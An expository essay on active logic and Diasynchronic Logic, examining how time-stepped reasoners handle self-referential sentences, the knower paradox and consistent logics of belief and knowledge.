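Logicians usually study the set of all conclusions that follow from given premises. In 1986 Drapkin and Perlis, in *Step-Logics*, proposed studying instead which conclusions a reasoner has reached at each step. Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2008), in *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*, illustrate the difference with Andrew Wiles. While he was working on Fermat's Last Theorem, his beliefs already implied it, but he did not know it was true until he had completed his proof.

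Active logic grew out of this proposal. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990), in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*, say that an early version has "a kind of real-time self-reference" that affects the course of deduction. The reasoner's clock advances in timesteps. The University of Maryland's *Active Logic, Metacognitive Computation, and Mind* suggests thinking of a timestep as about a tenth of a second, in line with how fast people perform elementary mental tasks.

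At each timestep the reasoner has a knowledge base, the list of sentences it currently accepts. The list always includes Now(t), where t is the current timestep. Between one timestep and the next, the reasoner adds only what follows from the list by a single application of a rule. Brody and Perlis illustrate this with three sentences and the rule modus ponens, which derives B from A and A → B.

| Timestep | Knowledge base |
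|---|---|
| 0 | Now(0), p, p → q, q → r |
| 1 | Now(1), p, p → q, q → r, q |
| 2 | Now(2), p, p → q, q → r, q, r |

The sentence r follows from the original three, but the reasoner does not accept it until timestep 2, because it first has to derive q. An inheritance rule copies sentences from each timestep to the next, except for Now(0), which would be false at timestep 1.

Because the reasoner keeps track of time, it can also reason about its own earlier reasoning. If a sentence was not on the list at timestep t, the reasoner can record this at t + 1 after looking through the list. Checking the list is far easier than FairBot's task of proving that a search will fail, because it involves only what the reasoner has concluded so far.

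Anderson and colleagues define an inference as sound when the conclusion is correct one timestep after the premises. By this definition, inferring "not Now(t)" from Now(t) is sound. In classical logic no consistent sentence implies its own negation, but here the premise belongs to one timestep and the conclusion to the next.

### Contradictory beliefs

If the knowledge base contains both A and "not A" at timestep t, a rule adds the record Contra(A, t) at t + 1. The inheritance rule then copies neither A nor "not A".

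Anderson and colleagues use the example of Fred, who believes that John is happy, that John is from the Midwest, and that if John is from the Midwest, he is unhappy. These beliefs are inconsistent from the start, but Fred has not noticed. One timestep later he concludes that John is unhappy, and only then do his beliefs include a sentence and its negation. At the next timestep he records the contradiction, and neither sentence is copied forward. Fred can derive "John is unhappy" again from his other two beliefs, so it returns, but "John is happy" does not. The basic rules therefore favour whichever belief the reasoner can derive again, which need not be the correct one. Active logic has further mechanisms for deciding which belief to keep.

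In classical logic Fred could also conclude anything. Anderson and colleagues prevent this by labelling the occurrences of each basic sentence and treating occurrences with different labels as different sentences. The labels describe what a reasoner has not noticed. Any inconsistent list can be made consistent this way, because no two occurrences can conflict if each has its own label. A conclusion about the world is sound if it follows classically from some consistent version of the list, after any sentence that appears together with its negation is removed. A logical falsehood such as "not (A → A)" does not follow from any consistent list, so it does not follow from Fred's beliefs.

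### Moments made of many timesteps

Active logic gives a reasoner access to the current time and to its past. In *Incorporating Elements of a Processual Self into Active Logic*, Brody, Cox and Perlis (2014) wanted a process that observes itself and responds to the observation at the same time, which they call a processual self. A program that reads a log of its own actions and changes its behaviour comes close, but the log records only past actions. Observing and responding at a single instant seems impossible.

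They avoid the difficulty by treating a run of several timesteps as a single present moment, an idea they take from Nicholas Humphrey's "thick time". Within a moment, a thought at one timestep can refer to a thought at another. If we count the whole moment as a single thought, that thought refers to itself. They call this momentary self-reference.

Their example is an agent that says "I was speaking in French, but now I'm speaking in English", and decides how to finish the sentence only after starting it:

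1. The agent has a record of its previous language, French, and its current one, English. It reads the first entry and says "I was speaking in French".
2. It compares the two entries and infers that the language has changed.
3. It reads the second entry and says "but now I'm speaking in English".

The finished sentence describes the language in which the agent utters it. But no single step refers to itself, since each one only reads a record or uses the result of an earlier step.

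The alternative is instantaneous self-reference, in which a term refers to itself at a single timestep. Brody and colleagues define a predicate that reports whatever the reasoner is inferring at that instant. But that inference is the report itself, so the predicate can only report itself and, as they concede, accomplishes nothing.

The 2014 paper leaves open how long a moment should be. It might be a fixed number of timesteps, such as 20, or however long it takes to think one thought. Diasynchronic Logic takes the second option, so each moment lasts as long as it takes to produce one sentence.

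### Two languages for one sentence

Diasynchronic Logic uses two languages. The controlling language is a version of active logic and operates timestep by timestep. It builds sentences of the object language out of tokens, which can be words or whole formulas, and it places at most one token per timestep. The main expressions of the controlling language are these:

| Expression | Meaning |
|---|---|
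| β(s) | The current sentence begins at timestep s |
| γ(t) | The current sentence ends at timestep t |
| α(T, t) | Token T occurs at timestep t |
| thisMoment(m) | The current moment is number m |
| κ([n], f) | When the function f finishes, its result replaces the placeholder [n] |

The expression thisMoment(m) can stand for "this sentence" because it picks out the current moment, and each moment has exactly one sentence. Like Now(t), it is true of a different number later.

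If the formula α(T, t) is in the knowledge base before timestep t, it expresses the agent's plan to place token T at t. At t it represents the placing itself, and afterwards it is the agent's memory of it. The end marker γ can also begin as a plan, and the agent can change it while the sentence is in progress.

At this level, deduction is slower than in active logic. In one example, the agent produces the tokens "p → q" and "p" during moment 0 (timesteps 0 to 3). This makes q a potential inference rather than adding it automatically, and the agent produces q in moment 1 (timesteps 4 to 5). If there are several potential inferences, a preference rule selects one. This keeps the agent from producing too many consequences, but it may never draw some of them.

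A further rule prevents the agent from ending a sentence that still has an unfilled placeholder. If such a sentence is due to end at the next timestep, the rule moves the end one timestep later, and repeats this until a function supplies the missing value. Brody and Perlis point out that if no function has the task of filling the placeholder, the moment never ends.

### "This sentence lasts 3 timesteps"

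The agent starts with the sentence "This sentence lasts [0] timesteps" and a function that subtracts the start time from the end time. Brody and Perlis suppose that the function takes two timesteps to run.

| Timestep | Sentence | Planned end | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | lasts [0] timesteps | 1 | The function starts |
| 1 | lasts [0] timesteps | 2 | The placeholder is empty, so the end has moved |
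| 2 | lasts 3 timesteps | 3 | The end has moved again, and the function returns 3 − 0 = 3 |
| 3 | lasts 3 timesteps | 3 | The sentence ends |

Once the function has replaced the placeholder, the planned end no longer changes. At timestep 2 the sentence is a prediction about when it will end, and the agent makes it come true by keeping to its plan. If the function were slower and took five timesteps, the planned end would be 6 by the time it finished, and the sentence would give its length as 6.

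One of the trace's two flaws is how it counts timesteps. By Brody and Perlis's definition, β marks the first timestep of a sentence and γ the last, and both belong to it. The sentence therefore occupies four timesteps (0, 1, 2 and 3), but subtraction gives three, just as a trip from Monday to Thursday takes three days by subtraction but falls on four dates. The finished sentence is false unless "lasts 3 timesteps" means that three ticks of the clock pass between start and end. Adding 1 to the function's result would correct this.

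The other flaw concerns the information available to the function. Brody and Perlis assume that a function has access to the knowledge base as it was when the agent called it. But at timestep 0 the planned end was 1, so the function would return 1 − 0 = 1. To return 3, it must read the end marker when it finishes.

Both corrections are easy because replacing one number with another does not change how many timesteps the sentence takes, whereas in the letter-counting sentences each new number could change the count it was supposed to match.

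### "This sentence has 5 words"

In this example the agent utters words instead of deriving formulas. Brody and Perlis imagine an agent that begins knowing only that it wants to say something true about the number of words in its own utterance, though an agent could also plan all five words in advance. It utters one word per timestep and calculates the number of words by subtracting the utterance's start time from its end time.

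| Timestep | Word uttered | What the agent works out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | It will start at timestep 1 with "This sentence has" |
| 1 | This | It will finish with a number and "words", and end five timesteps from now |
| 2 | sentence | The end is therefore timestep 6 |
| 3 | has | The number of words is 6 − 1 = 5 |
| 4 | 5 | The word for timestep 4 is "5" |
| 5 | words | |

The agent works out the number just in time to say it at timestep 4. If it had taken one timestep longer, it would have had nothing to say then.

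The subtraction gives the right answer here because the words occupy timesteps 1 to 5 and the end marker is on timestep 6, when the agent says nothing. If the end marker were on timestep 5, the agent would say "This sentence has 4 words", which is false. One of the published formulas puts it there by placing the end four timesteps ahead instead of five. This looks like a mistake, since Brody and Perlis go on to use timestep 6.

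The agent also has to delete the rule "the end is five timesteps from now" after using it once. Otherwise it would apply the rule again at timestep 2 and move the end to timestep 7, then to 8 at the next timestep, and the end would always be five timesteps away.

### A head count that takes too long

Reporting one's own word count is harmless but not very useful. Brody and Perlis's more practical examples involve an agent that counts people entering a room to find out whether the room is over capacity.

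In the simplest version, 8 people arrive at timestep 1, another arrives at timestep 3 and 3 more at timestep 5. Each arrival moves the planned end two timesteps later, so the agent can correct its sentence before finishing it. The result is roughly "There are 0, no, 8, no, 9, no, 12 people". A special operator marks each correction, and the corrected sentence is true if its last version is true when the moment ends. Once the count reaches 12, the agent knows the room is over capacity, so it ignores later arrivals.

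In the version that uses self-reference, the agent also monitors how long its sentence is getting. It has three additional rules:

- If the planned end is later than timestep 20, this is taking too long.
- If this is taking too long, summarise.
- To summarise, find the largest number of people counted so far and state that there are at least that many.

According to Brody and Perlis, the agent sees 8, then 9, then 10, then 11 people. More keep coming, but by then it is past timestep 20, so the agent settles for "at least 11". From this it can later conclude that the room is over capacity, which does not require an exact count.

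The table for this example ends with 38 people because the agent treats each sighting as a group of new arrivals and adds it to the total.

| Timestep | People sighted | Total in the published table | Total if each sighting is a running count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 10 | 9 | 17 | 9 |
| 12 | 10 | 27 | 10 |
| 19 | 11 | 38 | 11 |

Applied to the totals in the table, the summarising rule would produce "at least 38". To produce "at least 11", the table should have listed the new arrivals, which are 8, 1, 1 and 1. The mistake does not affect the conclusion about capacity, because either summary establishes it.

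The timing needs a larger fix. The sentence is initially planned to end at timestep 2, and the first arrival postpones the end only to timestep 4. Nobody else arrives until timestep 10, so the sentence would end before the second sighting, and the rule about timestep 20 would never apply. In the simplest version, each arrival came early enough to postpone the end. For a longer count, the agent needs a rule that keeps the sentence going as long as the agent is watching the door.

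In this example, the judgement "This is taking too long" belongs to the controlling language, while the sentence that is taking too long belongs to the object language. This is again momentary self-reference, in which the moment as a whole contains a thought about itself, but one sentence within it is about another.

### Can the logic express a liar?

The time at which a sentence ends, like its word count, does not depend on whether the sentence is true, so none of these sentences is paradoxical. In Kripke's terms, "This sentence lasts 3 timesteps" would have level 0, like "1+1=2".

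Brody and Perlis call their self-reference non-paradoxical, but do not test the logic on a liar sentence. The tests below apply their rules to cases they do not discuss.

Suppose the agent begins the sentence "[0] is the same truth value as false", with a function that is supposed to replace [0] with the sentence's own truth value. No value would be correct. Inserting "true" would give "True is the same truth value as false", which is false, and inserting "false" would give "False is the same truth value as false", which is true. But the function never returns either value:

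1. A sentence with an empty placeholder is unfinished and has no truth value yet, so the function cannot return a value until the sentence is complete.
2. The sentence cannot end until the function fills the placeholder.
3. The planned end therefore moves one timestep later at every timestep, for ever.

The sentence never ends, never becomes true or false, and never leads to a contradiction. The same happens to "[0] is the same truth value as true", although either value would fit. The logic treats liars and truth-tellers alike in this respect, as Jaakkola and Kuusisto's games do. A sentence can also fail to end without being paradoxical. A function that tried number after number in "This sentence comprises N letters" would search forever, because no number fits.

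This avoids a contradiction, but the agent produces one sentence at a time, so it would never have another thought. Deciding that the sentence is taking too long would not help, because the rule postpones the end for as long as the placeholder remains. The agent needs functions with a time limit. For example, a function could check at timestep 10 whether the current sentence has a truth value yet. It would find none, because the sentence is unfinished, and the agent could then complete it as "This sentence had no truth value at timestep 10". The completed sentence is true, and it resembles the sentence "This sentence is not true by stage 1" in Kripke's language.

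The placeholder rule does not block a liar sentence that has no placeholder, such as "This sentence is not true", which is complete as soon as the agent has placed its last word. The agent cannot express this sentence in the published language because that language has no truth predicate. The logic therefore avoids paradox partly by limiting what the agent can express.

Suppose we add a truth predicate to active logic, with rules for inferring "A is true" from A and A from "A is true", each taking one timestep. Let L be "L is not true", and suppose the agent accepts L at timestep 0.

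1. At timestep 1, the agent adds "L is true". It still has L, which is "L is not true".
2. At timestep 2, it records a contradiction, and the inheritance rule copies neither sentence.

What happens next depends on whether the truth rules share a restriction with active modus ponens, which does not apply to a premise whose negation is also on the list. If they do, neither sentence returns, and the agent is left with no opinion about L. If they don't, each sentence leads to the other, so both return at every timestep. In either case, active logic would not prevent the paradox, but it would keep the agent from deriving arbitrary conclusions from the contradiction.

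The 2014 system did include a truth predicate, which its agent used to record general laws, such as that "P or not P" is true. Brody and colleagues asked whether the system could generate a sentence like "This sentence is false" and interpret it coherently. They left the question for future work, but remarked that an inability to do so might indicate a weakness in the system's deductive powers. The 2022 paper does not return to the question. It also omits active logic's predicates for belief and contradiction for simplicity, and notes that a fuller version would include them.

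### What is missing from the logic

Brody and Perlis present Diasynchronic Logic as an initial sketch, and no computer program implements it. They assume that the controlling language can quote object-language sentences but do not specify how. The functions that fill placeholders run outside the logic, so the logic does not count the timesteps they use.

Brody and Perlis also think that the logic as it stands is unlikely to be sound or complete. It might be incomplete because the preference rule may pass over some consequences for ever. Its soundness is in doubt because much of what determines the next sentence happens in the controlling language and does not appear in the object language. An observation can lead the agent to produce a sentence that does not follow from its earlier ones. They expect the controlling language on its own to be sound and complete, but have not proved it.

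The theory of what the formulas mean is also unfinished. Brody and Perlis mostly use the semantics that Anderson and colleagues gave for active logic, and define the new vocabulary separately. But the older semantics assumes a world that never changes, whereas people keep entering the room in the head-count example. Its language also lacks variables and quantifiers, which Brody and Perlis's rules use. It names sentences level by level, so a sentence can contain names only of sentences from earlier levels. This rules out direct self-reference by name, much as Tarski's hierarchy does. The phrase "the sentence at the current moment" avoids that restriction, so we cannot assume that results about the older language carry over.

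No later paper appears to develop the logic, but active logic itself has run on a robot that keeps track of its own speech. *Reasoning with Grounded Self-Symbols for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brody, Barham and colleagues, 2016) describes a problem with a robot that was supposed to point at another robot, Julia, whenever it heard a command containing her name. It pointed and said "I see Julia and I'm pointing to her". Then it heard itself say "Julia", took this as a new command, and repeated the cycle until someone stopped it.

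In the repaired system, while the robot is uttering certain words, its knowledge base contains a sentence stating that it is uttering them. If the robot hears those words during that time, it infers that it is the speaker and does not react. If it hears nothing, it asks whether its microphone is muted. The robot reasons about an utterance while producing it, as a Diasynchronic Logic agent would. Changing the utterance partway through, as in the head count, would be a further step.

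### Strong and weak self-reference

Brody and Perlis describe their logic as an attempt to approach what Perlis calls strong self-reference. In *Consciousness as Self-Function* (1997), Perlis argued that most of the self-reference logicians study is weak, because something outside the sentence has to complete the reference. His examples include "This sentence is false" and "This sentence has five words". He argues that these words express nothing on their own, and that "this" refers to the sentence only because a community of speakers interprets it that way.

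He thinks that a robot called Ralph that stores the sentence "Ralph is American" has a similar problem. In storing it, Ralph does not refer to himself unless something connects the name to the robot. Adding "I am Ralph" and "'I' means the robot with this serial number" only adds more expressions that need to be connected to the robot.

In strong self-reference, an agent would refer to itself, without outside help, as the thing doing that very referring. Perlis suggests three conditions: the agent models an action it is performing, the modelling is part of the action, and the model includes this fact. He offers these as rough guides and admits they are not as clear as one would like. He thinks someone who says "I am now speaking English" meets them.

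Perlis's main argument that agents need this ability is about deadlines. Suppose that Ralph must order a new arm within 24 hours. He must not spend too long planning how to order it, so he has to monitor the time he spends planning. But monitoring also takes time, so he has to monitor that too, and so on without end. As *Stop the World! I Want to Think!* also argues, planning is an activity like any other, and an agent must recognise that it is planning. Perlis concludes that Ralph has to regard the planning and all the monitoring as the activity of one system, himself.

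In active logic, stopping the regress seems to take less than Perlis's three conditions. Every inference, including one about the time, uses a timestep on the same clock. In the head count, once the planned end is past timestep 20, the agent needs one timestep to conclude that this is taking too long, another to decide to summarise, and a third to place the summary. The clock counts all three, so the agent doesn't need a second monitor to time the first. It only has to set its limit a few timesteps before the real deadline.

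This solution assumes that a timestep always takes about the same amount of real time. Anderson and colleagues note that checking what the agent has not yet concluded takes longer as the knowledge base grows, so they move older beliefs to a log file. *Ensuring Trustworthy and Ethical Behaviour in Intelligent Logical Agents* (Costantini, 2024) limits the work of self-monitoring in another way. Its method checks only the conditions that a designer considers relevant, when needed or at a chosen frequency, rather than monitoring an agent's whole state continuously.

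Perlis also hypothesizes that consciousness consists in strong self-reference. The deadline argument gives this hypothesis little support if a shared clock is enough to stop the regress.

The distinction between strong and weak self-reference has also changed since 1997. Bojadziev objected that it applies to reference in general, not only to self-reference. The word "snow" on a page depends on a community of speakers just as much as "this sentence" does. Perlis (2000), in *What does it take to refer?*, agrees completely but still thinks self-reference deserves special attention, because he holds that all referring involves a kind of self-referring.

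Brody and colleagues say in the 2014 paper that reference in digital computers seems weak at first sight, because programmers and users decide what a pattern of electrical activity stands for. But they suggest that a program that examines its own state may refer strongly, because the examining is directly causally connected to what it examines.

The end marker in Diasynchronic Logic is a good candidate for such an exception. It both describes and determines when the sentence ends. If a programmer renamed the marker, the agent would still stop at the same timestep. The agent's utterance "This sentence has 5 words" is a mixed case. The number comes from the agent's own clock, but "sentence" and "words" mean what they do only because English speakers use them that way.

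## "I do not believe this sentence"

Brody and Perlis left active logic's belief predicate out of Diasynchronic Logic for simplicity. An agent with this predicate can form sentences about whether it accepts those same sentences. These are riskier than sentences about word counts, because a good reasoner's beliefs should depend on what is true.

Let K be a predicate meaning "I know", and let KA abbreviate K applied to ⌜A⌝. If the agent's language contains enough arithmetic, the diagonal lemma gives a sentence D for which the agent's theory proves D ↔ ¬KD. In words, D is "I do not know this sentence".

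### The knower paradox

Thomas Bradwardine discussed a version of this sentence in the fourteenth century. Kaplan and Montague (1960), in *A paradox regained*, rediscovered the problem, which became known as the knower paradox. It needs two principles about knowledge:

- **Truth.** KA → A, for every sentence A. Whatever the agent knows is true.
- **Necessitation.** If the theory proves A, it also proves KA. Whatever the agent proves, it knows.

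The derivation takes six lines.

1. D ↔ ¬KD, by the diagonal lemma.
2. KD → D, by Truth.
3. KD → ¬KD, from lines 2 and 1.
4. ¬KD, from line 3.
5. D, from lines 4 and 1.
6. KD, from line 5 by Necessitation.

Lines 4 and 6 contradict each other. The same argument with "provable" in place of "known" showed that a consistent PA does not prove the reflection principle □A → A for every A. That only meant PA is weaker than we might have expected. The principle Truth is harder to give up for knowledge, because nobody can know something false, such as that 7 is even.

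Richard Montague turned the paradox into a theorem in 1963. The theorem, as stated in *Languages with Self-Reference II* (Perlis 1988), is that any theory that contains enough arithmetic and obeys both principles is inconsistent. Perlis also proves a version that replaces the arithmetic with a function for substituting one expression into another.

One might object that Necessitation is too generous, since it lets the agent know things that it proved by using assumptions about its own knowledge. But a weaker set of assumptions also leads to a contradiction. Bolander, in *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge*, gives Montague's theorem in this form:

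- Truth holds.
- The agent knows every instance of Truth: K(KA → A).
- The agent knows what follows from its knowledge by modus ponens: K(A → B) → (KA → KB). This principle is called Distribution.
- The agent knows every theorem of arithmetic.

Arithmetic proves D ↔ ¬KD, and therefore (KD → D) → D. The agent knows both this conditional and KD → D, so by Distribution it knows D. By Truth, D holds, so the agent does not know D.

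### What changes for belief

Beliefs can be false, so a belief predicate B should not obey Truth. Belief here is all or nothing. At first, "I do not believe this sentence" looks harmless. An agent who believes it has a false belief, and an agent who doesn't believe it misses a truth, but neither case is a contradiction.

Richmond Thomason found in 1980 that trouble returns if the agent trusts itself. He kept the last three of Montague's assumptions, with B in place of K, and added two more:

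- **Positive introspection.** BA → BBA. If the agent believes something, it believes that it believes it.
- **Consistency.** ¬B(A ∧ ¬A). The agent never believes a contradiction.

Let D now be equivalent to ¬BD. The agent believes BD → D, because it believes of each sentence that if it believes that sentence, the sentence is true. As before, it follows that the agent believes D. By positive introspection it believes BD. But it also believes D → ¬BD, so it believes ¬BD, and Consistency fails. If we drop Consistency, the assumptions no longer contradict each other, but they describe an agent that believes everything.

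Löb's theorem has already ruled out the same kind of self-trust for a reasoner's proofs. One response is for the agent to be more modest and admit that some of its beliefs may be false. Modesty is not enough, however, if the agent also notices everything that it does not believe. Suppose that it has negative introspection, ¬BA → B¬BA, as well as the positive kind:

1. If the agent does not believe D, it believes ¬BD.
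2. It knows that ¬BD is equivalent to D, so it believes D.
3. The agent therefore believes D in any case.
4. By positive introspection it believes BD, and by the equivalence it believes ¬BD.

Bolander (2005), in *Self-reference and Logic*, reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. He imagines an agent that moves blocks and uses sentences to represent both its world (e.g. "The black box is on the floor") and its beliefs about that world. He argues that if the agent takes its introspection to be correct, it will accept BA ↔ A for every A. This is schema T, which Tarski showed to be inconsistent with arithmetic.

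That step seems too strong. A → BA means that the agent believes every truth about the blocks, whereas trusting its introspection only means trusting its reports about its own beliefs. But the four-step argument above assumes only that the agent has introspection, draws the obvious conclusions and accepts the equivalence for D, and a consistent agent cannot do all three.

### Belief as an operator

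Most logics of knowledge and belief treat "the agent knows that" as an operator, which attaches to a sentence itself, as "not" does, rather than to the sentence's name, as a predicate does. D can't be written with an operator, because it would have to consist of ¬K followed by D itself, and no finite string contains itself as a proper part. S5, the best-known logic of knowledge, includes Truth, Necessitation, Distribution and negative introspection, and is consistent.

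The drawback is that the agent can express less. An operator must attach to a specific sentence, so the agent cannot use it to think "Some of my beliefs are false" or "I know everything that she knows". Operators also interfere with ordinary reasoning about identity. Suppose Bill and Kathy share a telephone number, and John knows Bill's number but has never heard of Kathy. If we may replace "Bill's number" with "Kathy's number" wherever it occurs, we get the false result that John knows Kathy's number. A predicate avoids this because the phrase is inside quotation marks, where the replacement does not apply.

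Perlis argues that operators are safe only while the rest of the language is too weak to refer to itself. People comment on wording all the time, as in "If you had said 'John' instead of 'Mr Smith', I would have understood", and he thinks a reasoning agent needs to do the same. So he adds to S5 a way to name and alter expressions, and a restricted truth predicate T that is consistent on its own.

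1. The agent can now form a sentence R equivalent to "I do not know that R is true", which is ¬K T(⌜R⌝). Here K is an operator, and T supplies the self-reference.
2. The restriction on T does not affect R, so R is equivalent to T(⌜R⌝).
3. By Necessitation and Distribution, knowing one is equivalent to knowing the other.
4. R is therefore equivalent to ¬KR, and the six-line derivation goes through again.

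In *Operators in the Paradox of the Knower*, Grim likewise holds that switching to operators does not by itself avoid the paradox. A logician who wants both a knowledge operator and a general truth predicate still has to restrict some principle.

### Restricting the principles

Perlis prefers to keep the predicates and restrict the rules they follow, starting with the truth predicate. *Languages with Self-Reference I* sets out a theory of quotation in which an agent can name any of its own expressions. A name consists of a number, a colon and that many symbols, so 5:(x=y) names the string (x=y), and 7:5:(x=y) names that name. Another function joins named strings, so the agent can build new names from parts.

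He replaces schema T with T(⌜A⌝) ↔ A*. We get A* from A by moving every negation inwards and then past T, so that "B is not true" becomes "The negation of B is true". This changes nothing of substance for a sentence that never negates T. For the liar L, it makes "L is true" equivalent to "The negation of L is true" instead of "L is not true", which blocks the usual contradiction.

Perlis proves that the schema is consistent using a predicate much like Kripke's "closed off" one. Classical logic applies throughout, but with this predicate L holds although T is false of L. Perlis accepts this odd result because he reads T as "grounded and true".

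He gives the example of Bill, who tells Sue that whatever John said about him is a lie. John said that Sue can trust what Bill says. Sue can conclude that neither remark is true in Perlis's sense, and her other beliefs are unaffected.

In the sequel, Perlis applies this to the knower. He defines belief as provability in a fixed theory, and knowledge as belief that is also true in the restricted sense. Necessitation holds only for belief, and Truth only for knowledge. The six-line derivation now stops at line 5. The agent believes D because it has proved D. But T is false of D, so the agent does not know D. That is what D states, so there is no contradiction.

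The drawback is that some of what the agent proves does not count as knowledge. Even "L or not L", a truth of logic, does not count, because T is true of neither half. The theory is also what Perlis calls static. It defines belief as provability from a fixed list of axioms, so if the agent learns something new, "I believe" still refers to what it could prove before.

Another approach keeps the principles but applies them to fewer sentences. Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque showed in 1988 that Montague's and Thomason's assumptions are consistent if they cover only "regular" sentences, in which K attaches to quoted sentences and never to a variable. "The agent knows Mike's telephone number" is regular. "The user believes that the system utters only what it believes" is not, because it generalises over everything the system utters. Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus extended the result in 1998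 to generalisations that explicitly cover only a safe class of sentences.

Bolander gives new proofs of both results and allows more sentences. He draws an arrow from each sentence to the sentences on which its truth depends. A consistent assignment of truth values exists if no endless path of arrows passes through infinitely many negations. The liar violates this condition because its path keeps returning to it, through a negation each time. The sentences he adds include "I believe something about love", which generalises over all sentences but does not put the belief predicate under a negation.

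Bolander also gives an example, adapted here to a blackboard, to show that his class is close to the limit. Suppose the sentence "There is a sentence on the board that I do not know" is written on the board. If the board also contains "0=1", the sentence is true and harmless. If it is the only sentence on the board, it amounts to D. As in Kripke's Watergate examples, we cannot tell from the wording alone whether the sentence is safe, so a restriction based on wording has to exclude it in both cases.

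Without such a restriction, the agent could become inconsistent because someone wiped "0=1" off the board. Bolander raises this worry about introspective agents in general, since their beliefs about the world change as the world does. The restriction keeps the agent consistent, but the agent's principles about knowledge then do not apply to D or to many ordinary remarks of the same form.

### Giving each belief a date

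All the assumptions so far treat the agent's beliefs as a single, unchanging set. Perlis suspects that this causes the trouble, because introspection takes time and an agent can at best look back at what it believed a moment ago. Suppose an agent has exactly two beliefs and notices this. If it adds the belief "I have exactly two beliefs", it has three, so the new belief is false, whereas "I have at least two beliefs" would have been true.

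Perlis mentions a layered theory, in which each layer refers back to the one before, but does not develop it in that paper. Active logic can support such a theory because its agent can consult its lists from earlier timesteps. Let E be the sentence "I do not believe E at step 5", and suppose nothing has led the agent to accept E by then.

| Step | Is E on the agent's list? | What happens |
|---|---|---|
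| 5 | No | E is true, but the agent has not yet checked |
| 6 | Yes | The agent looks through its list for step 5, does not find E, and records "I do not believe E at step 5" |
| 7 | Yes | The agent still believes E, and E is still true |

The record the agent makes at step 6 is E itself. Accepting E then does not make it false, because E is only about step 5, and the list for step 5 can no longer change.

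If the agent had already accepted E at step 3, perhaps as a guess about the future, it would have copied E from step to step and still believed it at step 5, which would have made E false. At step 6 the agent could have corrected this like any other mistake, by finding E on the earlier list, noticing the conflict, and dropping E.

Dated beliefs also make complete introspection possible again. The agent can notice everything that it did not believe at step t, as long as it records this at step t + 1, so its knowledge of its own beliefs is always one step out of date. It can't correctly accept "I do not believe this sentence now", because the sentence becomes false when the agent accepts it. The same holds for "I never believe this sentence", which is true if the agent never accepts it.

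Dates alone do not make the two principles of the knower paradox consistent. Take "I do not know this sentence at step 100", and suppose that the agent reasons with the principle that whatever it knows at step 100 is true. It can then go through lines 1 to 5 and prove the sentence before step 100, say by step 20. If the agent knows whatever it proves, and continues to know it, then it still knows the sentence at step 100, which contradicts what it proved. The agent with dated beliefs avoided this contradiction because it had no guarantee that its beliefs were true, and so had no reason to accept E in advance.

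### Giving up introspection

Instead of attaching dates to an agent's beliefs, we can weaken introspection, as Ahrenbach (2024) does in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*. He argues that people can reason about self-referential sentences and that advanced artificial agents will too, so a logic of their beliefs has to remain consistent when we add such sentences.

His test is whether Löb's theorem applies to the agent's beliefs or knowledge. The theorem follows from Distribution, Necessitation, positive introspection and a suitable self-referential sentence. It conflicts with Consistency for the same reason that PA, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. If the theory proves that the agent does not believe 0=1, then by Löb's theorem the agent does believe it.

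Ahrenbach finds that four standard systems "crash" in this way once the language allows self-reference.

| System | What it describes | Principles that clash with Löb's theorem |
|---|---|---|
| S5 | Knowledge | Truth and negative introspection, which together imply positive introspection |
| S4, in Jaakko Hintikka's version | Knowledge | Truth and positive introspection |
| KD45 | Belief | Consistency and positive introspection |
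| Kraus and Lehmann's system | Both | Those of S5 for knowledge; for belief, Consistency and a derived form of positive introspection |

He proposes two weaker logics that drop both kinds of introspection. They keep Truth for knowledge, Consistency for belief, and the principle that an agent believes whatever it knows. Each then adds a modest link between belief and knowledge:

- In Reasonable Löb-Safe Epistemic Doxastic logic, if the agent believes A, it does not believe that it fails to know A.
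- In the "Supported" version, which is weaker, if the agent believes A, it does not know that it fails to know A.

Ahrenbach rejects the stronger principle that an agent believes that all its beliefs are knowledge. He thinks it is overconfident, and it would also bring back positive introspection.

For belief, this removes an assumption that Thomason's argument needs, but the proposal does not work for knowledge. Both logics keep Truth and Necessitation, and the six-line derivation uses only these and D. It doesn't use positive introspection or Löb's theorem, so a logic can pass Ahrenbach's test and still be inconsistent once we add D. His proofs that the logics are sound and complete cover only the case without self-referential sentences, where S5 is consistent too. To allow D, he would have to restrict Truth or Necessitation for knowledge, as Perlis does.

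One of his arguments against the standard systems is also weaker than it looks. He points out that they often include common knowledge, which logicians define with a sentence that refers to itself: "A holds, and everybody knows this sentence." But D and the sentence in Löb's proof put knowledge of themselves under a negation or in an if-clause, and this sentence does not, so a logician can allow this harmless kind of self-reference without allowing the other.

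### Reasons that mention themselves

An operator for knowledge does not say why the agent knows something. In justification logic, the agent has to give a reason. Sergei Artemov's Logic of Proofs, the first logic of this kind, replaces KA with t:A, which means that t is a reason for A. Gass and Studer (2019), in *Self-referentiality in Justification Logic*, set out its axioms. (They warn that their paper contains several mistakes, but the axioms are Artemov's.) Three principles matter here:

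- If t is a reason for A, then A is true.
- If s is a reason for A → B, and t is a reason for A, then the combined reason s·t is a reason for B.
- Every axiom has a basic reason, written as a constant such as c.

A reason can support a statement that mentions that same reason. Ordinary proofs in arithmetic can't do this, because under the usual coding the code of a proof is larger than any number mentioned in it. But Roman Kuznets proved that some theorems of S4, and of several related logics, have counterparts in justification logic only if such reasons are allowed.

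The sentence "P, and I do not know P" can be true, as when it is raining and the agent has not looked outside, but the agent cannot know it. If the agent knew the whole sentence, it would know the first half, P. Since whatever is known is true, the second half would also hold, so the agent would not know P. Ordinary logics of knowledge therefore have the theorem ¬K(P ∧ ¬KP).

To prove a version of this with reasons, we have to say which reason for P the agent lacks. Call it t for now.

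1. Suppose that x is a reason for "P, and t is not a reason for P".
2. That sentence implies P, by an axiom of the form "If A and B, then A". Let c be a reason for this axiom.
3. Combining the two, c·x is a reason for P.
4. Since x is a reason for the sentence in step 1, the sentence is true, so t is not a reason for P.

Steps 3 and 4 contradict each other only if t is the reason c·x. For any other t, the agent may have a good reason to believe both that it is raining and that t does not support this. The axiom in step 2 therefore becomes "If P and c·x is not a reason for P, then P". The reason for this axiom is c, which the axiom itself mentions.

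Kuznets argues that such reasons are harmless if we think of them as templates. The constant c supports every sentence of the form "If A and B, then A". We can see that the template is valid without knowing what B states, so it makes no difference if B mentions c. Similarly, the rule "Every sentence should end with a full stop" applies without difficulty to the sentence that states it.

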